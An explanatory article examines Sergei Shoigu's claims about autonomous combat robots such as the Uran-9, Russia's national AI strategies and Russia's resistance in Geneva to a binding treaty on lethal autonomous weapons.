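# Russian Military AI Policy and Sergei Shoigu's Claims about Combat Robots

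## What Shoigu said about combat robots, and which machines he meant

Russian military AI policy covers the armed forces' use of artificial intelligence and robotics, the state plans behind it, and Russia's diplomatic position on weapons that choose their own targets. Russian leaders have made sweeping statements about AI since at least 2017, when President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in it will rule the world. The boldest claim about actual hardware came in May 2021, when Sergei Shoigu announced that Russia had begun serial production of combat robots able to fight on their own. Shoigu was defence minister until May 2024 and has since been secretary of the Security Council, which advises the president. Serial production means repeatedly manufacturing an accepted design in a factory, rather than building prototypes. The claim is hard to judge mainly because the meaning of "on their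 own" is less clear.

A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon over a radio or cable link. A partly autonomous weapon performs some tasks itself, such as navigation, while a person still picks the target. A fully autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Observers easily confuse the last two. When photographs of the KUB, a Russian drone that explodes on its target, emerged from Kyiv in 2022, several commentators suggested that Russia had used a "killer robot". Anna Nadibaidze, a military AI researcher writing for the Network for Strategic Analysis (2023), found no claim in Russian sources that the KUB chooses its targets. It apparently flies itself to a target that a person has already selected, which makes it partly autonomous.

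When a Russian minister says "combat robots" (*boevye roboty*), the term does not specify whether a human operates them. It often appears in Russian writing about fully autonomous weapons, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), but the defence ministry applies it to armed vehicles with a human operator. Military theorists prefer "robotechnical complex", which is no more specific. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) observed that Russian planners had not said what degree of autonomy they were aiming for. The planners expected autonomy to increase gradually, and at different speeds for movement, awareness of the surroundings and the use of weapons.

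### The statements, 2018 to 2021

Shoigu first promised the robots on 15 March 2018, at a forum called "Russia – the Country of Possibilities". A participant asked whether remote-controlled vehicles might soon do the fighting, with people only as operators and coordinators. Shoigu answered that this was already happening. According to TASS's *Combat robots for Russian troops to go into serial production this year* (2018), he added that the army had gone from 160 drones to almost 1,800 in several years, and that trials of combat robots were nearly over. "I hope that already this year we will start serial production," he said. Mine-clearing robots were already in serial production.

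Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian robotics at the American research organisation CNA, wrote the next day in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (2018) that Shoigu had specifically named remote-controlled vehicles as the priority, and that real battlefield autonomy seemed to be "proving elusive". Bendett reads a little too much into the exchange, since the questioner introduced the term "remote-controlled". But Shoigu accepted the description, and that is the clearest public hint of what sort of machine he meant.

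Three years later, on 9 April 2021, Shoigu inspected the 766th Production and Technological Enterprise at Nakhabino, outside Moscow. He spoke of widening the range of robots to include heavy mine-clearers, reconnaissance systems, robots to detect radiation and chemicals, and others to work on and under water. TASS's *Russia's top brass to continue work on expanding family of combat robots* described the plant's speciality as a tracked chassis for remote-controlled vehicles and mobile robots. Karnozov, who covered the visit for *Asia Pacific Defence Reporter*, took the main message to be that serial production had begun and that AI would greatly extend what the robots could do in the not-so-distant future.

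Six weeks later, on Friday 21 May, Shoigu said at New Knowledge, a three-day educational event, that serial production of combat robots had begun. In the TASS translation carried by the news site bm.ge, he said the robots were no longer "simply experimental" and were fit for science-fiction films, "capable of fighting on their own". The Turkish agency Anadolu, whose report Yeni Şafak printed the next day, gave the last phrase as "able to fight autonomously". Neither report mentions Shoigu naming a machine or explaining what it did without its operator.

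Shoigu's remarks in August 2021 were more concrete. On the 18th he told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* about a coming championship in controlling drones and robotic systems, which implies human operators. TASS's *Russia to hold robotics competition at Army 2021 military-technical forum* (2021) lists the event for 25 and 26 August. On the 26th, live on the Defence Ministry's television channel, Shoigu said that industrial production was under way. He said there were "already dozens of combat strike robots", with weapons that worked at up to 5 km, and that viewers would see more than one or two of them at Zapad-2021, the joint exercise with Belarus that September. TASS's *Strike robots to participate in Zapad-2021 Russia-Belarus joint strategic drills* (2021) includes no remark from him about the robots fighting autonomously.

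In the agency's account, Shoigu also did not repeat the phrase at the ministry's enlarged board meeting on 21 December, where the audience was best placed to question it. He reported there that the troops at Zapad-2021 had used serial-built strike robots in combat formations "on a large scale for the first time". TASS's *Russia employed combat strike robots on large scale in Zapad strategic drills* (2021) puts the whole exercise at about 200,000 troops. Bendett wrote in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) that the drill was scripted and that very few ground robots took part. Both descriptions could be true if Shoigu was comparing the drill with earlier exercises, which had used almost none.

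The May 2021 announcement came three years and two months after the hope of March 2018, but the actual delay may have been shorter. Military Periscope (2019) reported that in January 2019 Vladimir Dmitriev, the head of the arms maker Kalashnikov, said the army had accepted the Uran-9 combat robot and the first production lot was nearly finished. On that account, Shoigu's deadline was missed by only months, and the May 2021 announcement described something that had already happened. But on 1 October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov, commander of the Ground Forces, told *Krasnaya Zvezda* that the army would accept the Uran-9 during 2022 and then run trials to decide how many it needed. Cranny-Evans (2021), reporting on the interview for the defence publisher Janes, quoted the phrase "experimental military service". Dmitriev and Salyukov may have meant different stages of acceptance. Even so, Shoigu's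 words suggested settled mass production, while Salyukov's account shows that the army did not yet know how many robots it wanted.

### The Uran-9 and its control truck

Shoigu almost certainly meant the Uran-9. Of the three vehicles TASS listed at Nakhabino, it is the only one built to fight; the Uran-6 clears mines and the Uran-14 puts out fires. The Uran-9 also fits the 5 km figure Shoigu mentioned in August. Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018) gives its reach as 5,000 metres by day and 3,000 at night. The vehicle is effectively a small, remotely operated tank. It weighs 12 tonnes and carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, Ataka anti-tank missiles and rocket flamethrowers.

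The plans for Russia's first unit of combat robots, which Shoigu confirmed around the Nakhabino visit, put the crew in trucks. The unit would receive five systems, each with four robots and a control post mounted on a KamAZ truck, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Forming First Robotic Military Units* (2021). That makes 20 robots and five trucks. (Press reports that mention both five Uran-9s and 20, as MilitaryLeak's *Russian Armed Forces to Receive 20 Uran-9 Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicle* (2021) does within a few lines, are probably counting systems in one place and vehicles in the other.) The operators in the trucks would be connected to the robots by radio. Trees, buildings, hills and bad weather could all interrupt the signal, and an enemy could jam it, according to the Eurasia Daily Monitor article.

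Shoigu's phrase may still have been partly true. In *From Hype to Humiliation*, an otherwise scathing article about the vehicle for a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, Kohanets lists among its features limited autonomous functions for when the signal drops and "some limited ability" to detect, identify and engage an enemy without manual direction. Kohanets does not say under what conditions the feature works or whether anyone has seen it work, and a fallback for a broken link is much more limited than a robot that routinely fights by itself.

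The Nerekhta is much smaller than the Uran-9, at about a tonne, and comes in combat, transport and artillery-reconnaissance versions. The combat version has a heavy machine gun and can take a grenade launcher. Interfax reported in 2018 that the army would receive the Nerekhta. Bendett lists both vehicles among Russia's pre-war projects and noted that operators controlled all of them from fairly close by.

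The Marker comes closest to the robots in science-fiction films. The Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the American defence research agency DARPA, developed it to test autonomous movement using machine vision. The Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit* describes it as able to choose its own route, and state media reported that it had patrolled the Vostochny space centre in a "fully autonomous" navigation mode. Navigating autonomously does not involve deciding whom to shoot. Although the Marker had the best claim to autonomy, in 2021 it was a research prototype and not in serial production. The vehicle that was in production depended on a truck full of operators.

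### The trial in Syria

The Russian military had tried the Uran-9 in Syria before Shoigu's later statements, and the results were poor. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, made them public at a conference in April 2018, a month after Shoigu had said that trials were nearly complete. Bendett summarised the presentation that June in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018).

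The designers had meant an operator to control the vehicle from up to 3 km away, but among low-rise buildings the usable distance was 300 to 500 metres, so the operators had to sit close to the fighting. The testers recorded 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. The sensors could pick out targets at no more than 2 km, although the weapons had a range of 5 km. Because neither the guns nor the sights had stabilisation, the vehicle had to stop to fire. A translated text of the findings on the blog btvtinfo (2019) also lists six firing delays and one outright failure of the cannon, eight faults in the missile launch circuits, and two failures of the thermal sight. The rollers and suspension springs also had problems.

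The lost links bear most directly on Shoigu's claim, because a vehicle that can fight on its own should be able to tolerate ninety minutes without a signal. Anisimov treated the loss as a disaster, which it would be for a remotely operated vehicle. The researcher also listed low autonomy and trouble telling friend from foe among the general weaknesses of such machines, and expected them to be unable to take an effective part in combat for the next 10 to 15 years. Until then, Anisimov wanted them used against fixed, fortified positions, and only alongside other troops.

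The Uran-9 of 2021 may have been a better vehicle than the one sent to Syria, since three years is long enough to fix many problems. The maker's public answer was Dmitriev's announcement that the army had accepted it. Shoigu said in August 2021 that all the problems found in weapons during the Syrian campaign had been "rooted out", but the examples that TASS reported concerned aircraft and drones. Neither man gave a new control range or a new count of lost links to compare with Anisimov's, so the 2018 figures remain the best measurements available.

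### Absent from Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the obvious occasion to use dozens of strike robots, but Bendett, who searched Russian and English sources up to May 2024, found no deployment of the Uran-9 or the Nerekhta. Dmitry Rogozin, the former head of the Russian space agency, said in January 2023 that four Markers were on their way to the front and would detect and target Western tanks automatically. State media advertised the test, but Bendett found no report of what happened next. In 2026, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* still described the Uran-9 and Nerekhta as having "disappeared from view".

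UNITED24 Media's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20 Types of Ground Robots* lists the Uran-9, Marker and Nerekhta among the machines now working at the front, citing the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch. This looks like a misreading. Levytska (2026), in *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems in war*, drew on the same StateWatch report to say that these older projects "remained largely demonstrative" while newer robots went into action. StateWatch's *Russian Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs) in the War Against Ukraine* (2026) likewise says that products from the old state plants under sanctions mostly failed to reach the front or saw limited use. The robots that did reach it in large numbers are small and cheap, and mostly made by newer private firms. The most common, the Kurier, is remotely operated, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing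 combat ground robot fleet* (2026).

Because the Uran-9 has been absent from the front, nobody outside Russia has watched one try to fight. It may still be able to, since commanders may simply not want to lose an expensive vehicle to cheap drones. Shoigu's claims changed during the war. In April 2022 he credited "AI elements" with making the targeting of the Kalibr and Kinzhal missiles more efficient, and before leaving the ministry he was saying that the front badly needed robots to evacuate the wounded.

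### From robots to "colour revolutions"

Shoigu was still secretary of the Security Council on 2 December 2026, when Belogrudov (2026), in *Шойгу сравнил Рютте с прогуливающим уроки истории школьником*, reported his latest remarks about NATO. As secretary, he has spoken of AI mainly as something the West might use against Russia and its friends. In June 2026 he wrote a column for the newspaper *Izvestia*, *Принцип разрушения неугодных* ("The principle of destroying the undesirable"), about "colour revolutions", the Russian government's term for popular uprisings that it blames on Western governments. Shoigu wrote that those who order a change of regime see great promise in AI. According to RIA Novosti's *Запад применит ИИ для создания сценариев "цветных революций", заявил Шойгу* (2026), he wrote that they would use it to process data on the target country, find the weak points of its ruling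 elite and draft detailed plans for intervention. They could also map people's personal ties and political leanings to aim propaganda at particular groups. RIA Novosti's *Шойгу заявил о риске потери суверенитета из-за западных технологий* (2026) reported his warning in November that reliance on Western digital technology could cost a country its sovereignty in critical areas of government and the economy.

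Shoigu's subject changed with his job, from promoting weapons as defence minister to warning of threats as security chief, which is a reason to read each statement with its audience in mind. Nadibaidze places the May 2021 claim in a long official effort to present the Russian army as ultra-modern, mostly to Russians themselves. The venue fits that reading, because an educational event suits talk of science-fiction films better than technical questions about radio links.

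Shoigu's statements are still very strong evidence of where the ministry wants to go and what it wants the public to admire, because he returned to armed robots year after year, visited the factory and set up a unit for them. But they can't establish whether a Uran-9 can pick out and attack a target with its control truck switched off. That would take engineering figures like those Anisimov brought to the conference in 2018.

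## Putin's 2017 remark and the national AI strategy

Four years before Shoigu announced that combat robots were in production, Putin made the remark that many Western articles about Russian AI still open with. He was speaking at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, the first day of the school year. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), more than a million children were due to watch online. It was partly a careers event, and Putin's opening remarks were mostly advice about choosing a profession early. He also told the pupils that Russia faced strong competition from countries with bigger populations and better technology, adding that he meant competitors, not enemies.

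AI came up later in the lesson. Putin called it the future of all mankind and said that it brought huge opportunities and threats that were hard to foresee. He told the pupils that whoever took the lead in it would be "the ruler of the world". According to the news site GantNews, he then said it would be better if no single "pair of hands" gained a monopoly, and promised that if Russia took the lead it would share the technology, as it does with nuclear technology. Russia's nuclear sharing consists largely of selling reactors, so the offer was less generous than it may sound. Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) also carried the "ruler of the world" line, and reported his prediction that countries would fight future wars with drones and that the side with the better drones would win.

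Accounts of Putin's remark soon left out his warning about monopoly. VOA's *Russia Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to World Domination* (2017) presented the remark as part of a digital arms race with the United States, and quoted the security scholar Frank Cilluffo, who thought Putin was "sending a message". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, objected that "more excitable outlets" had turned it into a Russian plan to take over the world. The objection had little effect, and the scholarly article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with the remark, including the part about threats but omitting the monopoly warning. Dougherty and Jay (2018), in *Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the same portion and reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's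 former chief executive, was "very concerned" about the remark.

The missing half of the remark, about monopoly, matters because Putin has kept returning to it. In May 2019 he said that anyone with a monopoly in AI would "rule the world", according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. He plainly meant someone other than Russia, and he concluded that Russia needed "technological sovereignty" in AI for its economy, security and defence. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reported a similar warning. These warnings may be self-interested, since a country that is behind has good reason to oppose monopolies. But the 2017 remark is better evidence that Putin feared dependence on foreign AI than that he planned to dominate with Russian AI, and it doesn't mention what any Russian weapon could do.

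### The 2019 strategy

On 10 October 2019 Putin signed Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019), which approved a National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030. The decree gave the government until mid-December to draw up a federal AI project, and required yearly progress reports to the president and AI funding in every budget from 2020 to 2030.

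The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and achieve results on specific tasks at least comparable to a person's. The definition includes software, data handling and computing infrastructure. The strategy treats robotics and the control of unmanned vehicles as "related areas", which it describes as technologies with AI as an obligatory component. Taken literally, this description would classify even a remotely operated vehicle like the Uran-9 as AI, so the official vocabulary is as unhelpful here as it is with "combat robots".

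The strategy has three goals: a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI worldwide. Six objectives follow from these goals and cover research, software, data, hardware, skilled people and regulation. Most have checkpoints in 2024 and 2030, usually without a numerical target. Some were still very ambitious. By 2024, for example, Russia was supposed to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world.

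The strategy is almost entirely civilian. The uses it lists include predicting equipment failures, choosing drug doses, tailoring lessons to pupils and making customers more loyal. It names national security as a goal but does not mention weapons or the armed forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted that "guaranteeing national security" was the only military objective and that the strategy clearly favoured commercial AI.

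One of the strategy's binding principles rules out using AI to harm people intentionally. Applied to the army, that would forbid most AI weapons, because they are designed to do this. The drafters were most likely not thinking of the army. Some of the research priorities would still suit it well. They include modelling how bee swarms and ant hills make collective decisions, which is useful for coordinating groups of drones, and getting machines to break a difficult task into parts by themselves.

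### The 2024 revision and its targets

Putin revised the strategy with Decree No. 124, which Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* dates to 15 February 2024. The decree made about 40 pages of changes, according to TASS, and described Russia's problems much more frankly. The drafters listed a shortage of computing power, underdeveloped domestic AI, and too few skilled people and innovative researchers. They partly blamed restrictions by "unfriendly" countries.

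The 2019 version of the strategy claimed "considerable potential" for Russia to lead in AI and complained about a few dominant players without naming them. The revised version names the United States and China as the leaders, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Bondar interprets the revision as a decision to apply foreign algorithms and models in Russian industry, security and defence rather than compete in frontier research.

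The revision also put numbers on the ambitions:

| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop |
| AI graduates a year | 3,048 | 15,500 |
| AI services market a year | 12 billion roubles | 60 billion roubles |
| Corporate investment in AI a year | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
| Public trust in AI | 55% | 80% |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Reaching one would increase Russia's computing capacity almost fourteenfold, but a single American supercomputer, Frontier, passed that speed in 2022. The market target of 60 billion roubles was worth about $656 million when Putin signed the decree. These are the goals of a country trying to catch up in the use of AI, and meeting them all would still leave Russia far behind the leaders in computing power.

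The clearest signs of progress are in academic publishing. In *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, Russia's science ministry, Minobrnauki, counted 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals in 2024, against a plan of 90, and 111 papers at top-level conferences. The plan of 90 belonged to an older federal project with lower targets. Bondar gives the 2030 target as 450 a year for each kind of publication.

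Computing power is a more serious test of the strategy. In March 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin's government adopted a roadmap for supercomputers. According to the Russian site www1.ru (2026), each organisation had until then built its own centre without common standards, and no Russian machine was in the world's top ten in November 2024. That ranking depends on owners submitting their machines, and owners in a country under sanctions may prefer not to. But the government itself had named computing power as a weakness two years before the roadmap, whose adoption suggests that the weakness remained.

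### How the plans reach the armed forces

Bondar sorts Russian planning into three layers. The strategic layer consists of presidential decrees that set national goals. Below it, the tactical layer turns those goals into plans for particular sectors, such as the AI strategy. The operational layer consists of funded projects with deadlines and a responsible official. (The labels are confusing for anyone used to military writing, where the operational level sits above the tactical.)

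The main decree in the top layer dates from 7 May 2024 and sets national goals for 2030 and 2036. Under the goal of "technological leadership", it singles out unmanned systems, autonomous vehicles and AI. It also aims for Russia to rank among the top ten countries for research and development, with spending of at least 2% of GDP. Like the AI strategy, the decree presents these goals as economic policy.

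Alongside the civilian plans, Russia has the State Armament Program, a classified ten-year plan for re-equipping its forces. In June 2025 Putin ordered the new version to focus on introducing advanced technology, especially AI, and mentioned ground and naval robots among the future weapons. Two months earlier he had told the Military-Industrial Commission to give priority to building "protected" Russian AI into automated command systems. AI is now an explicit part of weapons planning, but these instructions don't specify which weapons will get it, when, or how much they will do without an operator.

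The draft strategy for unmanned aviation, which is public, looks closer to military use than the AI strategy does. The government wants Russian factories to make about 130,000 drones a year by 2030. Research priorities include swarm control and autonomous navigation, and the plan calls for navigation that works under electronic warfare. The military obviously needs this, but civilian operators in a country at war also have to cope with jamming.

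The projects in the bottom layer are more mixed. A federal programme called "Artificial Intelligence" is supposed to deliver at least 100 government services automatically by 2030, before anyone applies for them. It also includes an AI olympiad for schoolchildren and funds work on algorithms for autonomous decision-making. A separate national drone project plans 48 research and production centres and aims for Russian models to take 70% of the domestic market.

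The Defence Ministry has built up its own AI organisation alongside these plans. In March 2018, the same month he first promised serial production of combat robots, Shoigu addressed the ministry's first AI conference and urged military and civilian scientists to work together. The ministry was also planning Era, a research town on the Black Sea. Dougherty and Jay reported that more than 2,000 young military scientists would work there on AI, robotics, supercomputing and other fields. Michael Kofman, then at CNA, doubted that such a place would produce breakthroughs or attract the younger generation of developers.

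In 2022 the ministry set up an AI department and adopted a concept for developing and using weapons that use AI. The concept, which Russia has since cited in Geneva, leaves responsibility for using such weapons with people. This principle does not rule out either remotely operated or fully autonomous weapons, because an officer can be fully responsible for launching a weapon that then finds its own target.

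### The presidential commission and Belousov's priorities

Since late 2025 Putin has been moving AI policy closer to the presidency. In November 2025 he called for a National AI Headquarters that would stand above the ministries and coordinate the use of AI, particularly generative AI, in every region and major industry. He said existing working groups lacked the "administrative resource" to do this. He also insisted that defence and the security services use only Russian AI.

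Putin created a presidential commission on AI with Decree No. 116 on 26 February 2026. Bondar treats it as the result of the November proposals. Its tasks include Russian large language models, computing centres, electronic components and the energy to run them. Its members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB (the domestic security service), economic officials and technology companies such as Yandex. The 2019 AI strategy had left coordination to a government commission on digital development, so the military now has a more direct say in what had been mostly an economic programme.

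A draft law published for discussion on 18 March 2026 follows the same pattern. It would impose new rules on civilian AI developers and users from September 2027 but exempt defence and security. If it passes in that form, Russia's most detailed public rules on AI will not apply to weapons.

Andrei Belousov, who succeeded Shoigu as defence minister, has described the military use of AI in more practical terms than his predecessor. On 23 June 2026 he told graduates of military and security academies that the forces were actively introducing "elements" of AI and robotic systems, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti. Six days later he told war correspondents that bringing AI into the military was one of the ministry's priority projects. In remarks carried by RIA Novosti, he said drones mainly use AI to recognise images and lock on to targets automatically, and to navigate. The ministry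 was also supplying data to a new hardware and software system for all its drone units and working on AI for air defence. Belousov described the work as one of seven projects due by the end of 2026.

Belousov names functions, which Shoigu did not do in May 2021, but automatic lock-on can mean two different things. A drone may keep following a vehicle that its operator has marked, even after the radio link fails, or it may find and choose the vehicle itself. Image recognition is useful for both.

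### From strategy to weapons

Bondar concludes that progress under the civilian plans is "highly likely" to turn into military capability, because Russia has a wartime economy and outsiders can see little of its classified programmes. The wartime economy is a good reason, because drones, chips and trained programmers are useful to an army wherever they come from, and the defence minister now helps to direct the AI programme. Secrecy is a weaker reason, because it may hide large military projects but may equally hide delays and failures. Shoigu's Uran-9 had many such problems before a researcher made them public.

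The published plans also don't make it possible to trace how the money is spent. A new computing centre could be used to train a model for drones, a chatbot for Yandex or a system for paying benefits, and all three would count the same way toward the targets. Bondar also finds that successful Russian drones often began with volunteers and civilian engineers, and that the state got involved only after the drones had worked at the front.

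The Uran-9 also predates Russia's first AI strategy. The army had tried the vehicle in Syria by 2018, more than a year earlier, so the strategy cannot be the source of whatever autonomy it had. The published policy makes it plausible that Russia wants robots that fight on their own and is paying for some of the necessary technology, but it does not describe what the vehicles of May 2021 could do.

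## Russia's resistance to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Russia has opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons throughout more than a decade of talks in Geneva, and in November 2026 it largely got its way. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. They concern how much a weapon may do without a person, which Shoigu's phrase left vague, and Russia's diplomats have had to be more careful about autonomy than its ministers.

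### How the CCW decides

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty. Its main text contains little about particular weapons, and five attached protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and others. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Rules on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol.

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They held three between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE consists of government delegations and can only make recommendations. The parties make the decisions at annual meetings and at a review conference every five years.

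These bodies all work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. Any single country can therefore thwart an agreement, as the Associated Press report in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* put it. The practice also covers agendas and speaking times, which means that a state can stop a meeting before it reaches its subject. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A 2003 protocol deals mainly with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

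States can get around the veto by using Article 8 of the convention. It allows a state to propose a new protocol in writing and requires the UN to call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 parties. By September 2026, 70 parties supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That exceeds the threshold, but a government that praises negotiations in a speech may not want to force them on Russia and the United States. The conference would also still have to decide how to adopt its text.

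The veto lets Russia stop other states from using the CCW to set a standard that they would then hold Russian weapons to. Russia could keep its own weapons free of new rules without the veto, by declining to join a protocol.

### Russia's arguments and the replies

Russia set out its national approach in a working paper for the GGE in March 2024. In June 2026 it submitted a longer paper, on military AI in general, to separate UN consultations. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, reduces the Russian position to two propositions: humans must remain accountable for lethal force, and each state decides for itself how to ensure this.

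Russia's legal argument is that existing law already covers these weapons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break the law. States broadly agree that existing law applies but disagree about whether it is enough. Russia points out in the June paper that Article 36 does not explain how to conduct a review or oblige anyone to share the result, and presents this as flexibility. The obvious reply is that no other government can then tell whether Russia reviewed a weapon properly. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh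 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia adds that bans would be premature while states lack an agreed vocabulary. This was a fair point in June, but in September the GGE agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States told the preparatory meeting had "long eluded us". Russia told the same meeting that its position remained unchanged. The new description met a good part of Russia's objection, but not all of it, because Russia had also asked for an agreed definition of AI itself.

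Russia and its critics share a basic view of accountability. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. But she also called leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm "a moral red line" that better technology could not remove. Russia considers ethics an insufficient basis for restricting weapons and thinks raising it in the talks would only complicate the legal analysis.

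The greatest difference is over human control. Russia holds that each state should decide what form that control takes and, in Mako's account, has repeatedly rejected a single international standard such as "meaningful human control". In its June paper, Russia says states need not ensure control "exclusively through direct control". It lists other methods, including limits on target types and on an operation's area and duration, the ability to switch the system off, operator training, testing, and supervision of how factories make and dispose of parts.

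The list is very permissive. If an officer sent out a robot to find and attack tanks within a marked area for an hour, and could switch it off at any time, Russia could say that the robot was under human control, although it would be a fully autonomous weapon. Like the Defence Ministry's 2022 concept, the list is therefore as consistent with the most ambitious reading of Shoigu's claim as it is with a remotely operated Uran-9.

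The paper is also inconsistent about reliability. Russia lists it among the advantages of military AI and improving it as one way to maintain human control, but objects to discussing "reliability, explainability and traceability" internationally because it considers such categories subjective. The most charitable explanation is that Russia accepts reliability as a goal for its own engineers but refuses to let other states judge whether they have met it.

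### Precision and the drone war

Russia also argues that AI can make attacks more lawful. It expects AI to help armies tell civilians from soldiers because it can process more information than a person, improve accuracy and reduce human error. Mako's Lieber Institute article contrasts this argument with the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024. Russian drones have struck homes, civilian vehicles, hospitals and schools, and UN and Human Rights Watch investigators have described deliberate attacks on civilians as widespread and systematic.

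Mako's most telling example is the drone that its operator steers through a fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot break the link, so the operator can watch the target and call off the attack until impact. Russia offers this kind of timely intervention as a safeguard in Geneva, yet Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians in what people call a "human safari".

The example is strong evidence against trusting Russia's assurances, but weaker evidence about autonomy. Mako acknowledges that people still make the final decision to attack with these systems, so the casualty figures reflect how operators chose to use accurate weapons, as well as how many drones Russia launched. They don't show whether a machine choosing its own targets would hit more civilians or fewer. The figures also pose a problem for supporters of a treaty, because a rule requiring human control would not have stopped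 an operator from deliberately killing civilians, which existing law already forbids.

### The choice of forum

Finally, Russia argues that the GGE is the "optimal platform" for these questions because it balances humanitarian and defence interests and includes the states that are developing the technology. Russia dismisses smaller gatherings, such as the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, as attempts by a small group to write rules and impose them on everyone else. It says such rules would leave the leading countries free to act while holding back "undesirable" ones. Putin has made much the same complaint in his warnings about a monopoly in AI.

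India, Japan and South Korea joined Russia at the September meeting in wanting to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa wanted negotiations on a new instrument but also warned against moving them elsewhere. A treaty without the main military powers might change very little. Supporters of another forum can point to the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which states agreed outside the CCW after its consensus rule had held them back, although Russia joined neither treaty.

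Russia has also made the forum it defends harder to use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* reports that delegates had to continue the November 2024 meeting informally after a Russian procedural move, and that Russia had tried to obstruct civil society groups at earlier meetings. A year later the parties held a shortened meeting with no general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

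### From the first refusal to the September 2026 report

At the GGE's first session, in November 2017, Russia rejected both a ban and a moratorium. It argued that no working examples of such weapons existed and that states could hardly regulate what they did not yet understand. Shoigu's May 2021 statement would undercut one of his government's main arguments if he meant fully autonomous weapons, but not if he meant the Uran-9.

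Russia did accept the 11 guiding principles that the GGE agreed in 2019. Under them, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using these weapons, and the CCW is an appropriate place to discuss them. The principles are not binding, and Russia has based its later position on them.

Russia was less accommodating at the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough to pass a resolution. The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 in December 2024, and Russia voted against both. In its June 2026 paper, Russia advises against basing talks on either resolution because "a number of countries" had opposed or distanced themselves from such texts.

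Meanwhile the GGE was drafting what an agreement might contain. It met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026, the last day of meetings, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that most countries supported the draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources. The Russian mission did not comment. The GGE adopted a reduced version that day.

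NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, describes about 15 hours of closed-door bargaining. American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers on each side, reportedly removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that users consider ethics, and that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed sources, but Austria said on the record at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

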